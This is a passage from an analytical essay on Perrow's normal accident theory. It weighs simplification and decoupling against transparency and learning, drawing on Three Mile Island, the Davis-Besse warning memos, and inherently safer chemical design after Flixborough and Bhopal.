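# Managing errors in tightly coupled complex systems: simplicity versus transparency and learning

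## What a normal accident is, and the two remedies on offer

Normal accident theory explains why certain hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power and chemical plants, have serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged edition 1999). He argued that some accidents come from the way a system's parts connect, and that better valves and more alert operators would make them rarer but not rule them out. One proposed remedy is to build simpler systems with more slack. A rival remedy is to make systems and their failures easier to see, so that people can learn from small failures before a large one.

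### Interactions and coupling

Perrow classifies systems on two scales, the first of which is how their parts interact. He calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the expected production sequence, or if it falls outside that sequence but is plain to see. For example, a crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows what will happen next. An interaction is complex if nobody intended it, if it is so rare that operators forget it can happen, or if operators cannot see or understand it at the time. A system's interactive complexity is the degree to which its parts can affect each other in these ways, and it has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow classifies building F-16 fighter planes as linear and a university as complex.

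In one of Perrow's cases, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi near New Orleans, grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to open where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and met a series of explosions. Three small "empty" gas tanks stored just inside had burst in the heat, but the crew believed the oil was still producing explosive gas and gave up on that part of the ship. No designer had linked the oil tank to the engine room, but they were close together, and Perrow lists proximity as one source of complexity. Others are components that serve several subsystems, feedback loops, instruments that measure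 only indirectly, and processes that people only partly understand.

Perrow's second scale is coupling. A tightly coupled system has no slack. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to make the product, and the only buffers are those its designers planned. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, reorder the work or improvise a substitute. Coupling therefore determines whether anyone has time to step in before a failure spreads.

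The two scales vary independently, which gives a grid of four cells. The examples here come from Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: engineers can understand the failure, but nobody can isolate it | A nuclear plant: failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and spread before anyone understands them |
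| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line: a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end | A university: surprises are common, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision |

Perrow expects normal accidents in the top right cell. He warns that both scales are matters of degree, since even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions. In a *Book Review* (2011) of Perrow's work, written for a university course, Dick Piccard estimates that perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in a complex system, compared with 99 per cent in a linear one.

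In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail in a sequence that designers had foreseen. In a normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, several failures interact in a way that neither designers nor trained operators expected, and the operators often cannot work out what is happening until it is too late. Both kinds begin with the failure of a part. Perrow called system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system. The word misleads many readers, but he said it was "not a statement of frequency" and gave the example of dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

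As Piccard reports, American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth of these were accidents in his sense, meaning that the damage went beyond a single part or unit to a subsystem or the whole plant. He thought 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. Very few injured plant workers, and so far as Piccard knew, none had hurt anyone else.

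### Why another safeguard may not help

Engineers usually guard against the failure of a part with redundancy, meaning extra components or checks that should work when another fails. This helps against a single failure, but the extra parts have faults and connections of their own. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet metal, which never made it onto the blueprints. In 1966 the flow of liquid sodium coolant tore the metal loose and carried it to where it blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow counts this as a component failure accident, so it does not prove his theory, but it does show that a safety device can create a new way for a plant to fail.

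Redundancy has a second weakness, common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands. If they are independent, they fail together once in ten thousand. If a shared cause produces just a tenth of each one's failures, they fail together about once in a thousand, and most of the benefit the designers counted on is lost. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second, and that faith in the second had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

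Perrow borrows a sharper version of the point from E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*. Hagen traced such failures to complexity that engineers had added, often to prevent them, and complained that every proposed fix added more complexity. Cook (1998), generalising from medicine in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that the measures people take after an accident usually make the system more complex and more tightly coupled.

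Reorganising the staff is difficult too. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to debate and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But complexity calls for local discretion, because only the operators beside the equipment have much chance of understanding an interaction that no manual describes. A nuclear plant needs operators to follow procedures instantly and also to know when to abandon them. Perrow recognised the need for both central control and local discretion but wrote that he could find no way to have both. Researchers who study high reliability organisations, meaning organisations that run a hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, think that good ones manage it. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the core arguments in that dispute as remarkably stable over the years, which suggests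 that it remains unresolved.

Perrow's own policy advice went beyond reorganisation. He plotted technologies by how much catastrophe they could cause and how much the alternatives would cost, then divided them into three groups. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic.

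This sorting depends on more than the grid. It also counts component failure accidents, and it requires a judgement about the drawbacks of the alternatives. That judgement matters a lot for nuclear power. Piccard notes that Perrow's definition of high risk leaves out the main harms of burning fossil fuels, because those harms are diffuse and come from normal operation. A reader who counts those harms could accept the whole theory of accidents and still favour keeping nuclear reactors.

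### Simplify, or decouple

The first remedy combines simplification and decoupling. Simplification means removing parts, connections, hazards or rules so that fewer interactions are possible. Perrow's example is the jet engine, which is less complex than the piston engine. Decoupling means adding time, buffers or separation so that a failure in one part does not spread to others. For example, the DuPont family's gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware each had three massive masonry walls and a flimsy wooden side facing the water. The powder still blew up fairly often, but the blast went out over the river and the neighbouring sheds survived.

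People often recommend simplifying a system and loosening its coupling together, but the two can conflict because a buffer is one more part. Piccard describes a check valve that engineers put between two tanks to decouple them by stopping fluid from running backwards. For most of the valve's life, fluid flows through it in the right direction. When the pressure finally reverses, debris or corrosion may have jammed the valve, or it may close and then fail to reopen. Conversely, removing a standby pump makes a plant simpler but leaves it with less slack. Advice to simplify a system therefore needs to specify which connections should go and what was absorbing shocks before.

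Still, the case for this remedy is strong, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make it well in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They accept most of what Perrow says about redundancy but reject his pessimism, saying that redundancy was the only engineering fix he considered. They argue that it is cheaper and more effective to replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling. However, I don't think cost is the decisive advantage.

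These methods do not depend on foresight, so they directly address Perrow's problem of unforeseeable interactions. Nobody has to predict every way a ship might sink before giving it lifeboats, and a chemical that is not on the site cannot take part in an unforeseen interaction. Their working example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters.

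Simplifying a system makes it less efficient. Perrow mentions Canadian reactors that are reportedly more forgiving than the American designs and far less efficient. Redesign also can't remove the need for cooling after shutdown, because the fission products in any reactor keep giving off heat for days.

### See, and then learn

Transparency means making a system's state, design or failures visible, but the term means little unless the audience is specified. A gauge informs operators, an incident report informs a regulator, a conference paper informs engineers at other firms, and a published investigation informs anyone who reads it. Collective learning means that several organisations make changes because of a failure at one of them.

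Getting from transparency to learning takes several steps, and any of them can fail. In 1980 a light at the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in New York showed high water in the sumps, but for several days the staff thought the light was faulty. One sump pump had a blown fuse and the other a stuck float, so 100,000 gallons of water collected and covered the lowest nine feet of the reactor vessel. Information that people do believe can still be lost later. Perrow quotes an engineer who gave his peers a frank account of a failure at his chemical plant but feared that staff would move on and that "time will erode the memory of the catastrophe".

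Investigators can also draw the wrong lesson. Perrow complains that they blame the conditions they find at the scene, and no one visits the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Records of near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not, would partly correct this. In 1971, for example, a B-52 bomber heading towards a nuclear plant in Michigan crashed about two miles short of it. Perrow's book gives the margin as twenty seconds of flight.

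The best argument for learning starts from the British sociologist Barry Turner's work in the 1970s, which *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) summarises. Turner studied a series of disasters and found that warnings had preceded them and that acting on those warnings would have averted them. If that pattern is general, the knowledge needed for prevention usually exists somewhere, and the task is to get it to people who can use it. Cook adds that operators keep a system within safe limits only if they have experienced failure and know where those limits are. Learning is also practical because people can apply it to existing plants and aircraft without waiting for new ones.

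Downer himself thinks this argument does not apply to true normal accidents. The faults that combine to cause them are trivial, and they can be recognized as warnings only in hindsight because beforehand they look like a million other trivial faults. The same billion-to-one combination is also unlikely to recur, so learning from one normal accident may do little to prevent the next. That seems right, but learning can still help prevent component failure accidents, which are far more common and do repeat themselves.

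It may also draw the line between the remedies too firmly. Perrow writes that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, and that experience then showed people how to remove the unsuspected interactions and loosen the rest. He also has a category of "error-avoiding systems", which collect information on their errors, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). In such cases people learned from experience how to build a simpler system. Much then depends on how an organisation applies what it learns, for example whether it adds an alarm or removes the connection that made the alarm necessary.

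### What would count against the theory

Critics have complained for decades that Perrow's terms are too vague to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls the concepts ill-defined and says that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow places whole industries on his grid when individual designs within an industry differ enormously. He classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, for instance, but they would move them because spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Even Piccard, a sympathetic reader, mistakenly offers the assembly line as an example of efficient tight coupling, when Perrow's chart puts it among the loosely coupled systems.

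In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have judged how complex and coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the grid cannot explain those accidents.

Leveson and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that accident rates do not match the grid. They cite the dangers of mining, but Perrow classes most mining accidents as component failures. They cite refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing with a bad record, but his grid places chemical plants in the complex, tightly coupled cell. The theory predicts more accidents of one particular kind, so total accident rates cannot show whether it is right. Hopkins's point about scope is a stronger objection. By Perrow's own reckoning, none of the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez accidents was a true system accident, because people had made large, avoidable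 mistakes in every case.

The year 2000 date problem came close to being a public test of the theory. Perrow wrote beforehand that it "could be the quintessential Normal Accident", with small failures to read a date interacting across the world's computers. Many systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow afterwards credited the enormous repair effort and conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Both explanations are reasonable. But the theory is not yet easy to prove wrong, because chaos would have confirmed it, while calm only led Perrow to revise his estimate of the coupling.

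A fairer test would have researchers score individual designs for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, and compare only plants that handle similar hazards. Other researchers, who didn't know the scores, would sort the accidents into the two kinds. If the complex, tightly coupled plants had no more system accidents per year of operation than the simple, slack ones, Perrow would be wrong about his central claim. A few studies of refineries have attempted something along these lines. Perrow would also find it hard to explain a long period without even minor system accidents. A long period without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence against him, since he holds that catastrophes also require bad luck with the wind, a spark or a crowd nearby.

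Any such test must also specify whose foresight counts. An accident is "unanticipated" if no one imagined the sequence of events. It is less clear whether the term applies if one engineer imagined the sequence and wrote it down, but the operators never saw what the engineer wrote.

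## Three Mile Island: an unforeseen interaction and an earlier warning

Perrow built his theory on Three Mile Island, and his critics have used the same accident to dispute it. The operators on duty had never encountered the combination of faults that wrecked their reactor. But thirteen months earlier, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had described the most dangerous part of that combination in a memo. Whether the accident counts as unforeseen therefore depends largely on whose foresight is considered.

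### The morning of 28 March 1979

The plant's second unit was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps two circuits of water apart. Coolant under high pressure carries heat from the uranium fuel in the core to the steam generators. There it heats the water in the second circuit, called feedwater, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser keeps the coolant from boiling by holding a cushion of steam above the water. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high. If it sticks open, operators can close a block valve on the same pipe.

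At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., with the plant at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. A crew had been clearing resin from a filter in the feedwater system, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that worked the filter's valves. The same leak had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down within two seconds, as designed. The coolant could no longer shed its heat, so it expanded, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened. After eight seconds, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as before.

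At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. The light on the control panel depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position, so the operators believed it had shut. Emergency feedwater pumps had also started, but valves on both their lines were closed, possibly since a test two days before. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew when they had little attention to spare.

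About two minutes into the accident, the high pressure injection system came on automatically. This system replaces coolant lost through a leak, and its pumps were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operators turned one pump off and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The operators acted as they did because no instrument measured the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, which was high and still rising. They had learned in training not to let the system "go solid", meaning fill with water and lose the steam cushion that makes the pressure controllable. But as the core lost water, the coolant in the reactor started to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, raising the level there.

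There were other clues. The operators remembered the drain pipe behind the relief valve reading about 230°F, while the recorded data reached 285°F. They attributed the high temperature to leftover heat and to a valve that had leaked for weeks and kept the pipe hot. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, where the escaping coolant was collecting. More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. After 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators switched them off to protect them, which ended the forced flow through the core.

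Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagree about why. A Babcock and Wilcox representative had asked about the block valve on a conference call. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. The operators didn't turn the injection pumps back up for nearly another hour.

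According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the metal cladding on 90 per cent of the fuel rods failed. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, with 7.5 million curies retained in the coolant circuit and 13 to 17 curies escaping. The commission also concluded that the core would have survived, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

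### Why Perrow blamed the system

Babcock and Wilcox told the press that a single valve had failed and that the operators had then ignored correct procedure. The Kemeny Commission spread the blame more widely, but according to AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, it too traced the accident mainly to "people-related problems and not equipment problems". Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission, reached a different conclusion. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his later book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

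*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) lists four marks of a normal accident: warnings that make sense only afterwards, several failures of design and equipment, operator errors that nobody recognises as errors at the time, and a combined effect far larger than the separate failures would produce. Three Mile Island had all four. The stuck valve, the badly designed light and the unreliable temperature reading were each minor, but together they left the operators with falling pressure, a rising water level and a plausible explanation for every reading that might have alerted them to their mistake.

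The superintendent of technical support, who arrived at about 4:45, told investigators that he had never seen the pressuriser level go high while the pressure was low. Operator training dealt with accidents that had one main cause, because the number of possible combinations of causes is almost limitless. So the crew explained what they saw in terms of faults they knew. Perrow adds that they had to decide whether to cut back the injection pumps before anyone could have known that doing so was wrong, and a Babcock and Wilcox engineer agreed in testimony.

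The plant was also tightly coupled by nuclear industry standards. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas Perrow gives 15 and 30 minutes for two competing designs. The design had a commercial benefit because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

His account is persuasive about the operators but less so about the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident, because a better instrument might have been enough. A relief valve had also stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, where a mechanical indicator in the control room showed the valve's position, and the operators reportedly found the fault in about three minutes. Three Mile Island had tried to learn from an earlier failure. Its valve had stuck open a year before the accident, when operators had no easy way to tell its position, and the plant responded by installing a light that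 showed only the command sent to the valve. More transparency for operators can also have drawbacks. One Babcock and Wilcox official was reluctant to support a gauge for the water level in the core because he thought it would create other problems.

### Davis-Besse and the memos

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a similar event occurred at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same supplier. A relief valve opened and failed to close. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission records, the agency traced the fault to a missing relay in the valve's control circuit, and the coolant pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, described the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The editor who published the account wrote that the event began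 almost exactly like the one in Pennsylvania.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9 per cent | 97 per cent |
| What the instruments showed | Pressure falling, pressuriser level rising | Pressure falling, pressuriser level rising |
| High pressure injection | Operators stopped it | Operators cut it to under 100 gallons a minute |
| Block valve closed after | About 20 minutes | 2 hours 22 minutes |
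| Result | No serious consequences | Severe damage to the core |

Two different crews misread the same pair of signals in the same way, which supports Perrow's view that the operators at Three Mile Island weren't unusually careless. The earlier incident also means Babcock and Wilcox had already seen the crucial interaction in a real plant.

Some of its engineers understood this. One of them, Kelly, investigated at Davis-Besse, gave a seminar when he got back and wrote a memo proposing a warning to other plants. On 9 February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency core cooling, called the problem "a very serious matter" in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978). He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, with fuel that had been in use for some time, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.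 He proposed that operators be allowed to stop the injection only if the separate low pressure pumps had been steadily delivering more water than the high pressure pumps could for about ten minutes, or if the coolant had returned to its normal pressure and was no hotter than normal.

The proposal stalled between departments. Perrow traces it to the customer service division, where a manager named Karrasch said he had passed it to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it. Months later a colleague asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and he answered in passing that there was no problem. The colleague couldn't tell whether he meant that there was no problem with going solid or with uncovering the core, and did not pursue it.

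Others raised the same concern. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analyzed how a rising water level and falling pressure might mislead operators. Babcock and Wilcox received his analysis in April 1978 and took nine months to reply. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators were likely to make the same mistake, but the agency did not notify the utilities either. As the Kemeny Commission put it, Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks", and it could have prevented the accident.

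### Was it a normal accident at all?

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2001) argues that it was not, because management failures, above all failures to communicate information, readily explain the accident. He adds that this kind of explanation has worked for a wide variety of other disasters. Three Mile Island is the standard example of Perrow's theory, so losing it would seriously damage the theory. Hopkins suggests that Perrow's motive was to take the blame off front-line operators, and points out that a management explanation does this equally well.

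The Kemeny Commission's findings offer ample support for his argument, because none of them needs an exotic interaction to explain it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock and Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. (Perrow counts at least eleven earlier failures at other plants.) At Three Mile Island, analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened the reports of events at other plants. The reports then took months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The owner's procedures required operators to close the block valve if the drain pipe went above 130°F, but the pipe had been well above that for weeks and the valve was still open. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

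In 1981, Perrow had already worked out most of an answer to Hopkins's later paper. Utilities were then sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and the agency had no reasonable way to analyse them. Karrasch insisted that communication had not failed. His office had given the memo a low priority because it had more urgent work, some of it required by new safety rules. Perrow thought he was right, and that the priority looked wrong only afterwards. "The warning of an incomprehensible and unimaginable event cannot be seen", he wrote, because nobody can believe it. After any accident, investigators search until they find something that will pass for a neglected warning. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, believe that heeding warnings would have prevented many accidents, but even they observe that victims' lawyers invariably find a "smoking gun".

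This answer works well for the hot drain pipe and the lit alarms, since dozens of plants that never had an accident must have had similar signs. It works much less well for Dunn's memo, which described an event that had already happened. Dunn was a manager responsible for the subject, and he asked for one specific change.

Perrow also objects that operators can't always tell what kind of leak they have, so they might not know that a new instruction applied. Dunn's rule largely avoids this problem because it told operators what to do once injection had started, whatever the cause, and used pressures, temperatures and flows instead of a diagnosis. When the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps, neither of his two conditions held. If the crew had known and followed the rule, the pumps would have stayed on and, by the commission's estimate, the core would have survived.

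Perrow's reply is strongest on the engineering. The memo had stalled partly because other experts at Babcock and Wilcox feared that leaving the pumps on would make the system go solid, which can also cause serious damage. They changed their minds after the accident and sent new instructions to every plant with this equipment. Perrow reports that the instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and that the experts then moved them back towards the old version. The delay came from lost paperwork and also from the engineers' disagreement about which of two hazards was worse, since each possible rule made one of them more likely.

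On balance, Hopkins has the better argument about this accident. The operators did not anticipate the interaction, but people at Babcock and Wilcox, which designed the reactor, did, and a practicable rule would have dealt with it, so the accident is a poor example of one nobody could have foreseen. Dunn described this interaction beforehand, but it doesn't follow that someone will describe the next one. It would help to know how many equally specific warnings the company received in those years and set aside without harm. If there were hundreds, Perrow's complaint about hindsight would be much more convincing.

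### Learning from other plants

The industry responded mainly by creating the missing channel for sharing warnings between plants. Within the year, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and circulates reports of events among its members. This makes plants more transparent to peers and senior managers, somewhat like confidential reporting in aviation, but much less so to the public.

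In 1980 the median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns. By 2000 the median had been zero for three years running, according to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association. These shutdowns matter because each one requires the safety systems to work, as the loss of feedwater did in 1979. The report also cites NRC models in which the estimated risk fell by a factor of 3 to 7 at a range of representative plants.

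Even with a median of zero, the fleet can still have many shutdowns. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally on a jobs site, lists 774 scrams across the American fleet since 2011. Operators started 314 of them manually.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. NEI also credits the utilities, a strong regulator and rules that direct effort towards the largest risks. Because INPO was a national programme, there are no similar American plants outside it to compare. INPO's president pointed to timing, telling the NRC that automatic shutdowns per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988 and that the decline was clear before the agency took up the measure (letter accompanying Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*). But the NRC was changing its other rules over the same period. The gains weren't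 uniform either. By mid-1989, six of seven industry averages had levelled off or risen slightly, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (1989).

Financial incentives and the age of the reactors are two other possible explanations. A plant that doesn't shut down sells more electricity, so utilities would have wanted fewer interruptions even if they had learned nothing from Three Mile Island. The median share of capacity that plants had available rose from 62.7 per cent in 1980 to 91.1 per cent in 2000. Many reactors were also new in the 1980s, and staff usually get better at running a machine as its early faults come to light. Closing bad plants seems to explain little of the later trend, since NEI found that excluding closed plants barely changed the averages after 2000.

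In the same letter, INPO's president also warned that pressure to reduce the count could make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when necessary. He said that operators had been slow to shut down by hand in several events since early 1988, though he could not tie the delays to pressure from the regulator. Because of this risk, INPO did not publish figures for manual shutdowns. The NRC's staff denied that they were generally misusing the numbers but agreed to issue clearer guidance. The trend is therefore decent evidence that plants run more smoothly and have fewer occasions for an accident, but weaker evidence about how well their staff would handle an interaction nobody had reported before.

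### Taking the valve away

After talks with the NRC, Babcock and Wilcox also changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they depended less on the relief valve. The reactors could no longer keep running through a turbine failure, which had been a commercial advantage. The change would also tend to cause more reactor shutdowns, which is another reason not to equate a low shutdown count with safety.

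Passive reactors take the idea much further. They remove decay heat by gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of water, and so need fewer pumps and valves in an emergency. The best-known example, Westinghouse's AP1000, has a larger pressuriser, which absorbs swings in pressure and lets the designers leave out the kind of relief valve that stuck at Three Mile Island. Operators therefore have no indicator light for that valve to interpret.

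Westinghouse claims that the AP1000 has far fewer safety-grade valves, pumps, pipes and cables than earlier plants. A count of parts is only a rough guide to complexity in Perrow's sense. The AP1000 still needs certain valves to open in an emergency, including some opened by a small explosive charge, so that the pressure falls and water can drain into the core. The reduction is still worth having because it doesn't depend on an engineer's memo reaching the people who can act on it.

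Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as complex ones. Judging by the AP1000, such designs can still be very hard to build. The first American pair, at the Vogtle site in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than double the original cost estimate. The owners of another pair, in South Carolina, abandoned construction in 2017. A new design, unfamiliar construction methods and an industry out of practice all contributed, so the overruns are little evidence of whether the reactors will be safer to run. But they do affect how many get built. Most operating reactors are older designs, and their owners can add instruments, training and shared reports far more easily than they can remove a circuit of pipes.

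## Chemical plants after Flixborough and Bhopal: removing the hazard

Chemical manufacturers have more freedom to remove hazards than nuclear engineers, who can eliminate a valve but not the uranium. There are often several ways to make the same chemical product, and some need far less of the dangerous material. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, turned this into a design philosophy in the 1970s. CEP (2012), a chemical engineering magazine, describes his 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in which he argued that companies should eliminate hazards where they could instead of relying on safety systems and procedures. Engineers now call this inherently safer design.

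Kletz was responding to the explosion at Flixborough, in Lincolnshire, in June 1974. The plant oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, but each pass through the reactors converted only a little of it. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that most of the raw material had to go round repeatedly, getting a series of "free rides". Such a plant holds a large amount of hot liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point, and any leak turns to vapour and spray. He saw that the low conversion caused both the danger and the inefficiency. If each pass converted more of the liquid, the plant would hold less of it.

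### Four strategies

Kletz originally called his strategies intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, later put them in plainer words, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*. The ammonia example below comes from NSPE's *how make process plants inherently safer*, and the others are Kletz's.

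| Strategy | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | Keep so little of the material that a leak hardly matters | A long, thin tube in place of a large reaction vessel |
| Substitute | Use a less hazardous material or reaction | Carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid to adjust the acidity of drinking water, since any excess gas will not dissolve |
| Moderate | Use the material in a less hazardous form or under milder conditions | Ammonia diluted with water to 19 per cent, which does not boil off into a large cloud |
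| Simplify | Remove equipment and steps that the process does not need | A translucent plastic tank, which may need no level gauge |

The translucent tank shows that a design can sometimes be both simpler and more transparent. It has fewer parts than a tank with a gauge, and the operator can see the level directly instead of relying on an instrument that may be broken.

Most plants rely on controls other than removing the hazard. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes a hierarchy of four kinds of control: inherent, passive, active and procedural. In fire protection, replacing a flammable solvent with water is an inherent control because it removes the hazard. Fire insulation is a passive control because it works without anyone switching it on, but Kletz points out that it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can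 remove it and not put it back. A water spray is an active control because somebody or something has to turn it on, and the valves may not open. Training and emergency drills are procedural controls.

Only inherent safety measures remove the hazard. Many of the others add parts, which was Perrow's complaint about redundancy. Kletz applied the same reasoning to the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers improved the O-ring after the accident, but he asked whether the booster rocket's body needed to be made in sections at all.

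### How much was in the tank

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC) gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed more than 3,000 people almost at once. MIC was an intermediate, a substance that a plant makes at one stage and uses up at a later one. It is a volatile, highly toxic liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water, and water had got into a storage tank. Kletz commented that companies find it "convenient but not essential" to keep stocks of many such materials. After Bhopal, many companies drastically cut their stocks of MIC and other hazardous intermediates.

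A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 tonnes of MIC a year, a round figure rather than Bhopal's own. It might keep a 6,700-gallon tank, the size of one at a sister plant in West Virginia, which would hold about 23 tonnes when full. Or it might make the MIC as needed and pipe it straight to the next stage. Kletz cites an estimate that a pipe with a one-centimetre bore could in theory carry 1,000 tonnes a year.

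| | Full storage tank | 100 metres of one-centimetre pipe |
|---|---|---|
| MIC present | About 23 tonnes | About 7 kilograms |
| How long it would supply the next stage | 8.5 days | Under 4 minutes |

If the pipe broke and the operators took ten minutes to stop the flow, about 26 kilograms would escape, roughly a thousandth of what the tank could release. The calculation leaves out the MIC inside the reaction vessels, so the real reduction would be smaller. Water could still have got into such a system at Bhopal and caused a reaction, but there would have been far less MIC to heat up and escape, and limiting the release this way would not have required anyone to predict how the water would get in.

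The deaths would not have fallen in exact proportion, because they also depend on the wind and on who lives nearby. A modest cut in the stock would have achieved much less, because even one day's supply in this example is 2.7 tonnes, about a hundred times the release from the broken pipe.

### The same chemical in West Virginia

The sister plant was at Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide and later owners had made and stored MIC since 1966 to produce pesticides such as aldicarb and carbaryl. By 2008 the owner was Bayer CropScience, and Institute was the only site in the United States that stored large quantities of MIC. A plant in Texas also generated MIC but used it up moments later, as the National Research Council notes, so immediate use was already possible in at least one commercial process.

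In August 2008 a pressurised vessel called a residue treater exploded at Institute and killed two employees. The vessel was not used to make or store MIC, but an above-ground tank of MIC stood about 70 feet away, according to the National Research Council, and debris hit the steel "blast mat" around it. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board concluded that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe on the tank and released MIC.

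The explosion nearly caused a second, toxic accident only because the vessel and the tank were close together, the kind of proximity Perrow warned about. The added barrier helped the tank survive, but the board's finding implies that luck did too. If the tank had been empty, preventing a toxic release would not have depended on either.

Bayer then halted MIC production to reduce its stock and build underground storage. It intended to restart in February 2011 and continue until 2012. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to cancel aldicarb's registration, and Bayer concluded that some of its pesticides were no longer worth making. Local residents sued in February over the safety of restarting, and a court blocked the restart until it could hold a hearing. On 18 March, Bayer announced that it would not resume production because the delays had made it too late for that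 year's growing season.

The hazard was removed mainly because of a pesticide regulator, poor economics and a lawsuit, and not because of a safety review. The residents could sue only because they knew what was in the plant, so transparency to the public contributed to simplification at Institute.

### Why the owners had kept it

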